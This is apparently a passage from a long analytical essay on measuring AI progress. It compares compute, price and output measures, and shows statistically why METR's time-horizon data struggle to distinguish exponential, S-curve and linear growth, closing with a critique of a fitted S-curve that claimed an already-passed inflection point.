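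The existing scales also differ much more than the early thermometers did. When mercury read 50, alcohol read 44, and even water, which is poorly suited to thermometers, read 26. A model that is halfway from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 when the time horizon is measured in doublings is only about 7% of the way when it is measured in minutes. Thermodynamics did settle a choice between a temperature scale and its logarithm, but only with a law that connected temperature to heat and work. No comparable law connects capability to anything else. Researchers can instead measure quantities that are related to capability and already have units.

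### Training compute

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has a true zero. Researchers can use it to measure progress by asking how much more compute the old methods would need to match a new model. If the new methods reach some level of capability with 10²⁴ operations and the old ones need 6 × 10²⁴, methods have become six times as efficient at that level. This comparison requires only the judgement that two models are equally good, which stays the same however capability levels are numbered.

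Almost nobody retrains models with old methods to find out, so the factor has to come from a statistical model. Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is capability on their scale, F is training compute, k is the return on compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family all models share a training recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for each model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

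| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year (95% range) | Growth in "effective compute" per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times (2 to 10) | 21 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1 to 10) | 16 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7 to 50) | 98 times |

The last column combines the effects of better methods and larger training runs. If methods had not changed, compute would have had to grow by this factor, exp(0.55/k), each year to produce the 0.55 units of capability that the best models gained annually.

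The estimates differ so much because k affects the result in two ways. A smaller k attributes less of the progress to compute and more to methods, and it also makes each unit of better methods equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figures but had no strong reason to exclude them, so their central estimate of 6 times a year has a range of 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Other published estimates run from about 3 times a year to between 16 and 60. The compute needed for a given result halves every 7.6 months at 3 times a year and every two months at 60. All these estimates indicate that methods are improving, but they are too imprecise to show whether the rate has changed.

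Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from the outputs of other models, because their training runs understate the compute behind them. Training compute also doesn't include the computing power a model uses when it answers, which matters for reasoning models. The equation assumes that better methods save the same factor at every scale, but the saving could be larger for big training runs. And if the old methods could never reach some result, no amount of extra compute would make them equivalent to the new ones.

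### Exponential inputs and a straight line

We can use the same equation to quantify how exponentially growing inputs produce linear progress. With k at 0.168, every tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Better methods account for about 0.30 of the yearly gain of 0.55 units. Compute would contribute the remaining 0.25 if it grew about 4.5-fold a year.

People sometimes take logarithmic returns as a sign that progress is about to stop. But as long as compute keeps multiplying, slower growth in compute only makes the line less steep. Suppose that compute grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold:

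| Growth in compute | Better methods | Capability gain per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | Unchanged | 0.55 | 4.1 months |
| 1.5-fold | Unchanged | 0.37 | 6.2 months |
| 1.5-fold | Slow down in proportion | 0.15 | 15 months |

The last column uses Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to time horizons. The third row matters because researchers need compute to discover better methods. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr describes a model he built with Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin. It assumes that all improvement in methods ultimately depends on compute, which he concedes may be too strong. If the assumption is even partly true, the split between compute and methods is useful for accounting but doesn't show what would happen if one of them slowed down.

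A real flattening would require compute to stop multiplying. If compute grew by the same amount every year, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, it would add 0.12, then 0.07, then 0.05 units of capability, and the yearly gains would keep shrinking.

Prediction loss, which researchers use to study the returns to compute most directly, raises the same question of scale. It measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. In bits, the loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A loss of 3 bits is equivalent to guessing among 8 equally likely options, 2 bits to guessing among 4, and 1 bit to guessing among 2. If a model's loss falls by one bit a year, its progress is linear in bits but exponential in the number of options. Although loss has a true zero at perfect prediction, halving it does not necessarily double a model's capability.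 Reaction time also has a true zero, but a person who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent.

Researchers can use compute to test whether the training compute needed for a specified result halves every n months, which would be exponential growth in the strict sense. That result would not show whether capability doubles, because the unit does not establish how much capability a doubling of effective compute adds.

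### Revenue and willingness to pay

Money has a true zero too, and AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially. But revenue is price multiplied by the amount sold. If the price of using a model falls to a fifth and people use it ten times as much, revenue doubles, even if the model is the same. Sales of many new products grow exponentially while customers are still discovering them. Revenue can also understate progress, when competition forces a company to sell a better model for less.

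Revenue can test only whether sales are growing exponentially. Willingness to pay is closer to what forecasters want to know. If a firm would pay at most $1,000 a month for last year's model and $1,500 for this year's, the upgrade is worth $500 a month to that firm. This measures the size of the improvement, which a ranking of models can't do. But the $500 depends on what else is on the market. If a competitor gives away a model as good as this year's, the firm will pay nothing for the upgrade, although neither model has got worse. In a winner-take-all market, a tiny advantage can be worth a lot of money. So willingness to pay can test whether the value of AI to particular buyers is growing exponentially.

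### The price of a fixed level of performance

Tracking the price of a fixed level of performance avoids some of these problems. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that this price has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months. For higher-performance models the factor was almost 32, a halving every 2.4 months. But reaching the best available performance kept getting more expensive, and on some benchmarks a significant part of the apparent progress came from using costlier models. A graph of the best scores therefore combines improvement at a given price with evaluators' willingness to spend more.

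Each of these price declines is a real doubling claim about a stated level of performance, but combining them into a single figure for AI as a whole raises what economists call the index-number problem. When prices fall at different rates, the average fall depends on how much of each thing people buy, and they buy different things as prices change.

Suppose the price of basic AI work falls fivefold between the first year and the second, from $10 a unit to $2, while the price of advanced work falls 32-fold, from $320 to $10. Customers respond by switching to advanced work.

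| Basket | Cost at first-year prices | Cost at second-year prices | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought in year 1: 32 basic, 1 advanced | $640 | $74 | 8.6 times |
| Bought in year 2: 5 basic, 20 advanced | $6,450 | $210 | 31 times |

Both results are correct. The first measures how much cheaper the old purchases have become, and the second measures how much more the new purchases would have cost before. Economists often take the geometric mean, about 16 here, but that is a convention for combining the two results.

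The problem is worse in AI than for bread or petrol because the most interesting goods are new. A task that no model could do last year had no price then, so its fall in price is undefined. Leaving the task out of the index omits the progress that people want to measure. Even "the same performance" is ambiguous, since it usually means the same score on one benchmark, and two models with equal scores on a mathematics test may differ greatly at writing software. Choosing the basket therefore still requires choosing benchmarks, which a price in dollars was supposed to avoid.

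### Effects on work

The most direct approach is to measure what people produce with AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. All three measures are counts with a true zero, but how much AI appears to help depends heavily on which one is used.

A bottleneck could produce such a gap. Suppose that coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release and that AI speeds up nothing else. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of what it was, so releases become 1.3 times as frequent. Further improvements in coding then have less and less effect:

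| Speed of coding | 1 | 2.8 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of releases | 1 | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.56 |

The 36% is invented to match the two figures, and developers may also have spent the time they saved in other ways. But the example shows that output can level off while coding speed keeps doubling. A flat series of releases would be weak evidence that AI had stopped improving, for much the same reason that a benchmark score near 100% is.

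Output can also lag behind capability. People need time to learn new tools and reorganise their work, so a jump in output may come from a model that has been available for a year, or from software that finally makes good use of it. METR's studies of software engineers went from finding a slowdown of about 20% to finding a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats, while the time horizon rose from about one hour to about five. A change from −20% to +20% has no doubling time because it crosses zero, but speed relative to working without AI can be compared as a ratio. It rose from about 0.8 to 1.2, a factor of 1.5, while the horizon grew by a factor of about five.

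To test for exponential growth in AI's effect on output, researchers would have to repeat the same study, with similar workers and tasks, as new models come out. The result would apply only to that kind of work, and it would reflect what workers had learned about using AI between studies as well as improvements in the models.

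## Working out how much data separates an exponential from an S-curve or a straight line

Even if everyone agreed to measure capability in minutes of time horizon, the data might not show whether it is growing exponentially, along an S-curve or in a straight line. An S-curve far below its ceiling looks like an exponential, and an exponential is close to a straight line at first, as *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), a paper on fitting growth models in biology, points out. Algebra shows how long the three curves take to separate and how accurate the measurements must be to detect the difference.

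### How far an S-curve falls below its own early exponential

In the formula for an S-curve with ceiling K, y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), the 1 hardly matters long before the inflection point t₀, because the exponential term is then so large. Dropping the 1 gives the early exponential, E = K × e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the S-curve by this exponential gives

y / E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/K

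and therefore

(E − y) / E = y / K

The percentage by which an S-curve falls below its early exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. It is 10% below the exponential at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% below at the inflection point.

The time this takes depends on the early doubling time T. An S-curve reaches a share s of its ceiling at

t − t₀ = T × log₂(s / (1 − s))

so going from 10% to 50% takes T × log₂ 9, or 3.17 doubling times. With a doubling time of four months, roughly METR's figure for models since 2023, that is 12.7 months.

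| Share of ceiling reached | 1% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months from the inflection point | −26.5 | −12.7 | −8.0 | −4.9 | 0 | +12.7 |
| Early exponential divided by S-curve | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 2 | 10 |
| Doubling time at the current growth rate (months) | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 40 |

These gaps are small compared with the errors in AI measurements. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320. Even if a forecaster knew the early exponential exactly, it would contradict this measurement only if it predicted more than 729 minutes for the model's release date. An S-curve at 320 minutes would then be 56% below the exponential, which happens when it has reached 56% of its ceiling, about six weeks after its inflection point.

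Opus 4.5's wide interval is not unusual. According to METR, the intervals often extend by a factor of 2 in both directions, and an S-curve at its inflection point is below its early exponential by the same factor. The choice of statistical model adds more error. Reasonable alternatives to METR's logistic fit lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and an S-curve falls 35% below its early exponential only after covering 35% of the way to its ceiling.

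### How a fitted exponential absorbs the bend

In practice, forecasters don't know the early growth rate and have to estimate it from the same data they use to look for a slowdown. An exponential with a longer doubling time can then fit the slowing growth closely. For example, between 10% and 50% of its ceiling, an S-curve with an early doubling time of four months stays within 6% of an exponential that doubles every 5.5 months. By the time the S-curve reaches 90% of its ceiling, that exponential is almost three times too high.

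Averaging over many models can reveal a bend too small to see in any one of them. The next table gives the number of models needed if each model's estimate is as uncertain as Opus 4.5's, the errors are independent and the release dates are evenly spaced. A bend counts as detected when it is twice its standard error.

| Part of the S-curve observed | Time covered | Largest gap from the closest exponential | Models needed |
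|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% of the ceiling | 13.8 months | 1% | About 10,000 |
| 10% to 50% | 12.7 months | 6% | About 500 |
| 10% to 75% | 19.0 months | 16% | About 70 |
| 10% to 90% | 25.4 months | 29% | About 20 |

METR's January 2026 data include 11 models that were the best available when they came out. That would be too few even for the last row, where the curve has almost flattened.

Fewer models might be enough, because models tested on the same tasks share part of their error, and an error that raises every horizon by the same factor doesn't bend the trend. If only half of the error, measured in doublings, were specific to each model, a quarter as many models would be enough. But some shared errors affect long horizons more than short ones, and these bend the trend by themselves. METR has human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relies on estimates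 for the others. If those estimates are too high or too low, testing more models won't correct the error.

More precise measurements can also make up for having fewer models. METR's previous suite had 14 of these long tasks, and its interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. With errors that large, every number in the last column would be almost three times as high.

### Ruling out a straight line

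A straight line is easier to exclude, provided the record is long. Draw a line between the first and last points of an exponential that has doubled n times. Halfway through the period, the line is higher than the exponential by a factor of

(2^(n/2) + 2^(−n/2)) / 2

| Doublings covered | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line divided by exponential at the midpoint | 1.06 | 1.25 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 16 |

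An exponential and a straight line with the same endpoints differ at the midpoint by only 6% over one doubling, but by a factor of 16 over ten doublings. If measurements can be wrong by a factor of 2, a single reading at the midpoint can distinguish them after about four doublings, or 16 months at a doubling time of four months.

METR's record from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 covers 6.5 doublings. We can draw a line and an exponential through those two models and compare both with models released in between:

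| Model | Straight line | Exponential | Measured horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 140 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 minutes (3 to 10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 232 minutes | 92 minutes | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |

The straight line predicts horizons far too high for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if Opus 4.5's true horizon were only 170 minutes, the bottom of its interval, the line would predict 75 minutes for GPT-4o and 124 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still above both models' intervals. Steady growth in minutes therefore describes this period poorly. The exponential is much closer, but it still predicts five times GPT-4o's measured horizon. Rejecting the straight line doesn't establish that the horizon had a single doubling time throughout.

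A short recent window can't rule out either a straight line or an exponential. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled only 1.4 times. A line through those two models gives 222 minutes for GPT-5 and an exponential gives 198, both within METR's interval of 117 to 480.

A longer record doesn't help in the same way against an S-curve. If AI capability had doubled ten times and was still below a tenth of its ceiling, the S-curve would be within 10% of its early exponential throughout, so only data from nearer the ceiling could separate them.

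### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the problem with a general growth equation:

speed of growth = k × H(y) × y

Here k is the early growth rate, and H is a factor that slows growth by falling from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling, K. For a logistic curve, H is 1 − y/K. Early measurements provide plenty of information about k but very little about where H will reach 0, because H has hardly moved from 1.

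If the curve is exactly logistic, three perfect readings are enough to calculate the ceiling. For readings at equal intervals, with reciprocals u₁, u₂ and u₃, the formula is

1/K = (u₁u₃ − u₂²) / (u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂)

An S-curve with a ceiling of 100 could give three readings, one early doubling time apart, of about 0.99, 1.96 and 3.85. With exact values, the formula returns the correct ceiling of 100. If the third reading is 1% too low, the formula returns 49, and if it is 1% too high, the result is negative, which means that the fitted curve has no ceiling and grows faster than an exponential.

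Sandberg and colleagues also show that even perfect data may not be enough, because growth need not slow the way a logistic curve does. In one of their examples, H stays at exactly 1 until the curve reaches half its ceiling, then begins to fall. Up to that point, curves with very different ceilings are identical, so no number of perfect readings could distinguish them. The rule that the shortfall equals the share of the ceiling reached holds only for logistic curves. In this example, there is no shortfall until the halfway point.

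Many real processes could plausibly slow only late in their growth. For example, the first people to buy a new technology are often enthusiasts, and their purchases may reveal little about how many ordinary customers will follow. Choosing a logistic curve lets us calculate a ceiling, but, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, the certainty of that estimate is spurious if the data contain no information about the ceiling.

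Forecasts based on S-curves also tend to place the inflection point too early, often close to the present. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Peak oil forecasts had a similar problem. In 1956 Hubbert correctly predicted that US production would peak around 1970, but he also expected a global peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while world production rose. A curve fitted to AI data that puts the inflection point at about today is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown, even before considering that an inflection point can move when the scale changes.

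### How S-curve forecasts have performed elsewhere

The most optimistic estimate comes from simulations. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) summarises about 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling is below 20% with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives 95% confidence for roughly the same conditions and reports 40,000 fits, done with Alain Debecker.

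METR's data don't meet the accuracy condition, and nobody knows whether they cover half the curve, because checking that requires knowing the ceiling. The rule also accounts only for noise, not for the possibility that the real process follows some other curve.

Modis also acknowledges that fitting programs are generally biased towards a low ceiling, and that noisy data make the bias worse. He tries to compensate by weighting the data in several ways and keeping the highest reasonable answer. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replies that this error was within the expected range. That is a fair defence, but it also means that a well-behaved S-curve can easily miss by that much.

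Epidemics are a harder test because people try to forecast them while they are still growing. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a standard epidemic model, extended to include lockdowns, to Spain's daily COVID-19 cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model reproduced the past well but gave only a 26% chance that the existing measures would produce a peak. Its 95% range ran from a flattening epidemic to continued exponential growth. The peak came around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the peak doesn't show that the 26% estimate was wrong.

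Castro and colleagues then replaced the Spanish figures with noiseless data generated by their model. Forecasts based on data from the growth phase still varied widely, because tiny differences in the estimated growth rate multiply over time. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

Their most useful result for AI is that a bend in the curve can't show by itself whether growth is approaching a ceiling or continuing as a slower exponential. A lockdown too weak to stop an epidemic still slows it, so the curve bends and then settles into a second, slower exponential. Suppose the horizon's doubling time lengthened from four months to eight. An S-curve that began with four-month doublings has exactly this growth rate at its inflection point, and from there it could at most double. But the horizon might instead keep doubling every eight months, in which case it would grow eightfold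 in the next two years.

The analogy has limits. An epidemic can tip from growth into decline when a lockdown becomes slightly stricter, and it is this threshold that makes the Spanish forecasts so unstable. No comparable threshold is known for AI progress. Other outbreaks nevertheless show a similar pattern. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size settled down only once the data extended slightly beyond the turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* examined SARS in Toronto, where the second wave passed its turning point on 24 May 2003:

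| Data up to | Estimated maximum number of cases (range) |
|---|---|
| 25 May | 223 (200 to 247) |
| 29 May | 271 (241 to 302) |
| 2 June | 250 (246 to 253) |
| 6 June | 249 (247 to 250) |

The turning point was identifiable only a week after it happened. The first range narrowly excluded the final estimate, so the stated uncertainty was slightly too small.

### How long exponential trends in technology last

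A forecaster who can't see a ceiling in the data might fall back on what usually happens to new technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 53 of them, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each possible starting year, they estimated an exponential trend from only the previous five yearly changes and used it to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They could then compare 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

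Their basic model is a random walk. Every year the cost changes by a typical percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend and τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance of one yearly shock, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the second bracket comes from future shocks and the other from misjudging the trend. Taking square roots gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's shock:

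| Years ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 14 |
| Trend estimated from 16 yearly changes | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 |

The real squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, apparently because years of fast progress tend to follow one another. But the errors grew with the forecasting period much as expected, and longer records gave better forecasts. Costs fell slightly more slowly than long-range forecasts predicted, although the evidence for this is clear only for forecasts more than 11 years ahead.

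This is a reason not to assume that an exponential is about to bend just because all exponentials must end. It is weaker evidence about AI capability, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for showing no statistically significant improvement, and because a falling cost can be halved indefinitely without reaching a ceiling. They also had money as a unit, and even then they complain that televisions from different decades are not the same product.

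Under the random walk model, the estimated trend depends only on the first and last costs in the record, because the costs in between cancel out. If shocks to AI progress accumulate in the same way, testing 50 models from the same year reduces measurement error but reveals little more about the long-run trend than testing two. The 500 models in the earlier calculation would then be too few, since a run of negative shocks could bend the curve as much as an approaching ceiling.

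### A checklist for the data

Before fitting any curves, a tester can check four things:

1. How much of the range do the data cover? To exclude a straight line when errors are as large as a factor of 2, look for at least four doublings. To estimate a ceiling, look for data that extend beyond the inflection point. If the only evidence of an inflection point is the fitted curve, treat the ceiling as unknown.
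2. How many of the points are independent? Ten models tested on the same tasks share some of their errors, and ten models released in the same quarter share whatever helped or hindered progress in that quarter. The number of years may matter more than the number of models.
3. How large are the errors compared with the gap between the best-fitting versions of the rival curves? Comparing an S-curve with its own early exponential makes the test look too easy. Up to the inflection point that gap grows to 50%, but a refitted exponential can shrink it to 6%.
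4. Is there a reason to expect a ceiling that doesn't come from the curve? A percentage score has a known maximum of 100%, which leaves one number fewer to estimate. Otherwise, Modis recommends looking for something that multiplies while competing for a limited resource. Chips and energy are limited resources for AI, but to turn a shortage of them into a ceiling on the time horizon, someone would have to work out how many minutes the available supply could support.

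## Fitting rival curves to the time-horizon record

Analysts have fitted curves to METR's short, noisy record and reached different conclusions. Kwa and colleagues found exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve that passed its inflection point in June 2025. The LessWrong post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four shapes fit about equally well. All three analyses used METR's measurements, so much of the disagreement comes from their methods, especially how they measure the distance between a curve and the data.

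### How the error measure can pick the winner

Least squares, the usual way to fit a curve, chooses the curve's parameters to minimize the sum of squared errors. With time horizons, an error can be measured in minutes or in doublings (the difference between the base-2 logarithms of the actual and fitted horizons). Suppose three models released a year apart have horizons of 10, 40 and 90 minutes. The next table shows an exponential and a straight line fitted to these horizons, each with errors measured first in minutes and then in doublings.

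| Curve | Misses minimised in | Fitted horizons (minutes) | Squared error in doublings | Squared error in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Doublings | 11.0, 33.0, 99.1 | 0.11 | 132 |
| Exponential | Minutes | 14.5, 36.3, 90.8 | 0.31 | 35 |
| Straight line | Doublings | 9.9, 45.3, 80.6 | 0.06 | 115 |
| Straight line | Minutes | 6.7, 46.7, 86.7 | 0.39 | 67 |

Which curve fits better depends on the unit used to measure error. The best straight line has a smaller error than the best exponential when error is measured in doublings (0.06 versus 0.11), but a larger one when it is measured in minutes (67 versus 35). Switching from doublings to minutes also lowers the best exponential's growth rate from threefold to 2.5-fold a year.

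The two measures weight the models differently. Whenever a curve predicts half a model's true horizon, the error is one doubling. In minutes, the same error is 5 for the first model and 45 for the third, and squaring makes the third model's error count 81 times as much. A fit in minutes therefore follows the latest models closely and is barely affected by the early ones.

The table also shows why, for a fair comparison, both curves should be fitted to minimise the error measure used to compare them. The exponential in the first row has about twice the error in minutes of the straight line in the last row, but it was not fitted to minimise that error. The exponential that was has a smaller error in minutes than the line.

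Least squares works best when all the points have errors of about the same size. METR (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 2, which is one doubling at any horizon but is two seconds for GPT-2 and almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. That favours measuring errors in doublings, perhaps with a little less weight on the newest models, whose errors are larger. Doing so doesn't assume that growth is exponential or that doublings are the right scale for capability. An analyst can fit a straight line to horizons in minutes and still measure its errors in doublings, as in the third row.

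Analysts can also skip the estimated horizons and score a curve by how well it predicts which tasks each model solves. In METR's equation, doubling a model's horizon raises its log-odds of success by the same amount on every task, so this score also gives each doubling about the same weight, provided the suite has enough tasks of each length. Nguyen and Fithian used such scores on held-out data to compare ways of estimating the horizons themselves. METR's original method estimates separately how sharply each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A version that uses the same slope for every model beat it on 11 of 12 scores.

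### METR's comparison of curves

Kwa and colleagues measured the error of their fits in doublings of the time horizon. Their exponential had an R² of at least 0.96, while a straight line and a hyperbola both fitted poorly. Weighting the AI models differently in the fit made little difference.

An R² of 0.96 can still allow sizeable misses when the data cover a wide range. The horizons run from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a range of 11.7 doublings. If they were spread evenly over that range, the typical miss would be about 0.7 doublings, or a factor of 1.6, which leaves enough room for the trend to bend noticeably.

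Kwa and colleagues considered more flexible curves but did not report fits for them, because they had only 12 frontier models and thought extra parameters would mostly fit noise. One was a double exponential, whose doubling time changes. It can never fit worse than the ordinary exponential, which is a special case of it. Another was the S-curve, which looks exponential at first. They wrote that without any sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict" when or whether a plateau will come. This is a good reason not to forecast the date of a plateau, but it leaves open whether one is coming, as does rejecting the straight line and the hyperbola.

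### The S-curve that had already turned

Ge and colleagues took the 15 models that METR labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve to their time horizons in minutes and got an inflection point on 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27.37 for the logistic curve and 339.93 for METR's exponential.

Ge and colleagues present this as a correction of METR, which they say had placed the S-curve's inflection far in the future. In the version of its paper that includes o3, METR gives no such date and says only that the timing of a plateau is unpredictable. But Ge and colleagues are right that METR had not shown an S-curve to compare with the exponential.

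They also acknowledge weaknesses in their comparison. They tested neither curve on new data, though Epoch AI has since compared several curves on data left out of the fit. Their S-curve has an extra parameter. METR fitted its curve to minimise errors in doublings, while they minimised errors in minutes, which they concede makes the comparison unfair. They say their aim is to show that a plateau is plausible, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

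### Where the ceiling would be

Fitting an S-curve gives a strong prediction, because the curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. Ge and colleagues don't print their fitted ceiling, but it can be estimated from the models released around their inflection date, 6 June 2025. A LessWrong discussion started by tdko lists METR's horizons at the time as 92 minutes for o3, released seven weeks before that date, and about 113 minutes for Grok 4, released five weeks after it. A curve passing between them would be at about 105 minutes on 6 June, which puts the ceiling near 210 minutes, or three and a half hours.

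The published error also limits how high the curve can go. A mean squared error of 27.37 over 15 models gives a total squared error of 411, so the curve can't miss any model by more than √411, or about 20 minutes. It was therefore below 133 minutes when Grok 4 came out, and its ceiling must be below about 267 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same task suite. Ge and colleagues' list of models stops just short of it, although a comment under *How to game the METR plot* shows that the figure was public by 20 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on their preprint. This one measurement does not refute their curve, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 began at 1 hour 49 minutes. But including it would probably have raised the curve's ceiling and moved the inflection point later.

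METR (2026) estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. This figure comes from METR's newer suite, which gives o3 a horizon 29% longer than the older suite did and GPT-5 one 55% longer. Raising the 210-minute ceiling by the same percentages gives 270 to 326 minutes, less than half of Opus 4.6's 719 minutes. Even allowing for the uncertainty in estimating such long horizons, a ceiling of three to five hours now looks very unlikely.

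*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" because the first model released after the analysis did not fit the curve. It gives second place to solar power forecasts, which kept predicting that growth was about to level off.

The later version, an ICML 2026 position paper, has a more assertive title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats that the inflection point "has already passed" and mentions neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6. It adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

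### Why the S-curve fitted so well

The reconstruction in the next table shows why the figures of 27 and 340 differ. Its S-curve has an inflection point on 6 June 2025, a ceiling of 210 minutes and an early doubling time of 90 days. Its exponential doubles every 202 days and is the best fit to the same seven models when error is measured in doublings. The measured horizons all come from METR's older suite.

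| Model | Measured | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0.00025 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 41 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 66 minutes | 54 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 85 minutes | 64 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 130 minutes | 94 minutes |
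| **Mean squared error in minutes** | | 28 | 395 |
| **Mean squared error in doublings** | | 25 | 0.29 |

The errors in minutes are close to the published 27 and 340, although the table covers only seven of the 15 models. The S-curve's error is 14 times smaller than the exponential's when measured in minutes, but 86 times as large when measured in doublings. The large error in doublings is mainly due to GPT-2, whose horizon the S-curve puts at a quarter of a millisecond. That miss adds almost nothing to the error in minutes.

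A defender of the S-curve could reasonably reply that fitting GPT-2 no longer matters, but then the exponential shouldn't have to fit GPT-2 either. The long-run exponential's largest errors in minutes are for o3 and GPT-5, which both did much better than it predicted. It scores badly because recent progress was faster than the trend, which is an odd reason to conclude that progress is levelling off. If we leave out GPT-2 and refit the exponential to the other six models, still in doublings, it doubles every 144 days. Its mean squared error in minutes falls to 50, compared with 33 for the S-curve on the same six.

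The S-curve's remaining lead comes almost entirely from models with horizons of one to two and a half hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so one or two extra successes could shift these horizons considerably.

If Ge and colleagues had measured errors in doublings across the whole record, they would probably have found no inflection point in the past. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate always falls, but METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. A logistic curve therefore comes closest to this accelerating trend when its ceiling is so high that the curve looks like an exponential.

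### Multiplying S-curves

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of why growth might look exponential and then stop. In their second model, the horizon depends on two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the quality of the underlying language model, and "reasoning" is the gain from training it as a reasoning model. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The reasoning term is zero for models without such training. The two terms multiply because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model. On this account, larger models and more data drove the first wave of progress until they became too expensive, and reasoning then drove a second wave, beginning with o1-preview.

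The fit puts the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026, the latter exactly a year after the inflection point of the single S-curve. The combined projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so earlier data can't do much to distinguish the two.

A stack of S-curves can produce exponential growth. Suppose that each new technology eventually multiplies the horizon by ten and then adds nothing more, and that a new one arrives every two years. The horizon then grows tenfold every two years for as long as new technologies keep coming. Extrapolating the exponential means assuming that they will. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field, not the METR data, can settle whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning. This is the best argument in the paper, and it doesn't depend on the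 June 2025 inflection point.

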